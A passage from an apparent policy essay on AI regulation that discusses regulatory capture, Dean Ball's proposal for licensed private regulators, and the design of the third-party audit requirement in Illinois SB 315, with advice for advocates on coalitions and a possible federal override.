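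Some advocates of regulation share much of the worry. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI partly because he was disillusioned with the rules under discussion, recalled thinking that capture was the most likely outcome. At a minimum, he wanted developers to tell the public what their internal systems can do, and to publish the goals and limits their AI should have, along with the evidence that it has them. He also thought a complete pause would be harder to capture than a detailed rule, but that the companies were powerful enough to prevent one. Richard Ngo feared that the strictest proposals could cause a catastrophe, either through totalitarian control or by leaving AI to governments less able than companies to make it safe. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* sketches other ways heavy regulation could backfire.

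These arguments are strongest against permits and government-run development, which let officials decide who may build powerful AI. They are much weaker against reporting duties and audits, because an agency that can only demand information can do little for a lobby that wants to stop a competitor. The information it publishes also helps people outside government watch both the companies and the state.

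### Private regulators under public supervision

Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, also distrusts a central regulator and proposes several private ones instead. Ball worries less about pressure from developers than from teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies, whose work AI threatens. A single agency would give all of them one place to lobby for delays. Ball also expects Congress to underfund such an agency, as it has underfunded the office that enforces export controls on AI chips.

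Under the proposal, a government commission licenses private bodies that write safety standards and audit developers against them every year. Developers choose whether to join and which body to use. Those that earn a certificate are protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. They lose this protection if they break the standards or act recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. Ball compares developers to telephone companies, which fraud victims cannot sue just because a criminal used the phone. The protection could also stop above some level of harm, such as $500 million in damage.

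Developers may pick the most lenient body. To prevent this, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent body's licence, which would end the protection for every developer it had certified. A careful company would then avoid a lax body for fear of losing its protection over another company's accident. But the penalty may be too severe to use. If one body had certified most of the industry, revoking its licence would expose many companies to lawsuits at once, including some that had done nothing wrong, so officials might prefer to overlook its failures.

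The protection from lawsuits also appeals most to the least careful companies. If certification costs $20 million a year, a careless developer that expects to pay $100 million a year over misuse would join, while a careful one that expects to pay $10 million would stay out unless the certificate brought in customers. This is an advantage if the certifying body is strict, because the companies that most need supervision volunteer for it, but a lenient body would let them avoid lawsuits for much less than they would have paid and leave victims without compensation.

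Ball credits much of the idea to a 2023 paper by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, and notes that Clark co-founded Anthropic, which the scheme would cover. Legislators have begun to consider it. The federal draft of June 2026 would have had the government license the private organisations that audit developers, and Virginia has ordered a study of the approach, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

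### One audit rule, three drafts

The audit requirement in Illinois's SB 315 is a good case for testing all of this advice. Under the version the state Senate passed, a large developer must hire and pay a third party each year to check whether it has complied with the bill's section on safety frameworks. Payment may not depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", though Brundage and colleagues describe standards for this kind of assessment as still nascent. Developers may require auditors to work on their premises and stop them from taking notes or copies.

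The audit mainly checks whether a developer keeps the promises in its own framework, so a developer with vague promises can pass easily. DLA Piper adds that the signed law lets developers redact the published report and gives no state body an explicit right to the unredacted version.

Developers would pay for the audits under every draft and would pass some of the cost on to investors and customers, but the drafts would differ in other ways.

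| | If ideas lead | If interests lead | If capture is the main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters to recruit | Technical experts and sponsors from both parties | Auditors, insurers, business customers, and developers that already admit assessors | Attorneys general, and researchers with no clients in the industry |
| Who writes the standard | An expert panel that revises it as evidence changes | Developers, auditors and insurers, in negotiation | A public body that takes advice openly and publishes its reasons |
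| What to add | Tests of dangerous abilities, and a new audit after a major release | A phase-in, one audit that satisfies several states, and a link to government contracts | Full reports for the state, and auditors whom developers cannot dismiss |

For the version based on ideas, Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels. The lowest matches the best current practice, and they want the leading developers to reach the second soon. At that level, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's word. The top two are not yet feasible, so a law could require the second level now and commission research on the top two. They also point out that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks as a model changes, so a yearly audit is not enough.

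Someone building a coalition would use the White House accord, since six developers have already agreed to hire auditors. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, so the promise is weak. But a developer that already pays an auditor loses less from a law that requires one. The Senate's text also lets developers comply through a designated federal law if that law's audit requirements are at least equivalent, which gives them a reason to support strong federal audits.

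An advocate worried about capture would focus on who can dismiss the auditor. Suppose an audit firm earns $1 million a year in profit from a developer and expects to keep the client for six more years. An honest but damaging report carries a 50 percent chance of losing the client, for an expected cost of $3 million. Softening the report carries a 2 percent chance that an accident will expose the firm and destroy the rest of its business, worth $50 million, for an expected cost of $1 million. The firm therefore has a financial incentive to soften the report.

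Either of two changes would reverse the result. If a public body assigned auditors for fixed terms, an honest report would no longer put the contract at risk. If developers kept the choice but a public body re-examined one audit in ten and caught every softened one it checked, the expected cost of softening would rise to almost $6 million. Brundage and colleagues propose a body of this kind, modelled on the board that supervises the auditors of listed American companies. They also want standard contracts that stop developers from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and developers. Desai warns about firms that help to design the controls they later review, which suggests barring auditors from selling other services to the same client.

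### Advice for both cases

Some of this advice is sound whichever account is right. A finished bill helps both a legislator persuaded by the evidence and one who needs something to trade. Published evidence can persuade people, and it shows rivals, insurers and voters what they stand to lose. Government experts can judge arguments on their merits and are harder for companies to mislead. Secure funding for auditors protects the quality of the information that every later decision depends on.

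Other choices depend on which account is closer to the truth.

| Decision | Better choice if ideas lead | Better choice if interests lead |
|---|---|---|
| Where to spend the next dollar | Tests, research and briefings for officials | Coalition staff and campaigns |
| Accepting money from an AI company | Refuse if it makes the experts look partial | Accept, and limit the donor's say over the text |
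| A modest bill that could pass now | Wait if better evidence is close | Take it before opponents grow stronger |
| A federal override in exchange for audits | Refuse a long one, because the next incident may win a better law | Accept if the audits are strong, because the industry may offer less later |

The decision about an override is the most urgent because the new Congress meets in January 2027. An advocate who is unsure which account is right can ask for the two halves of the bargain, the override and the audits, to expire at different times. If the override ended after three years and the audits continued, developers would have to ask Congress for an extension, and Congress would have several years of audit reports to use in deciding whether to grant it.
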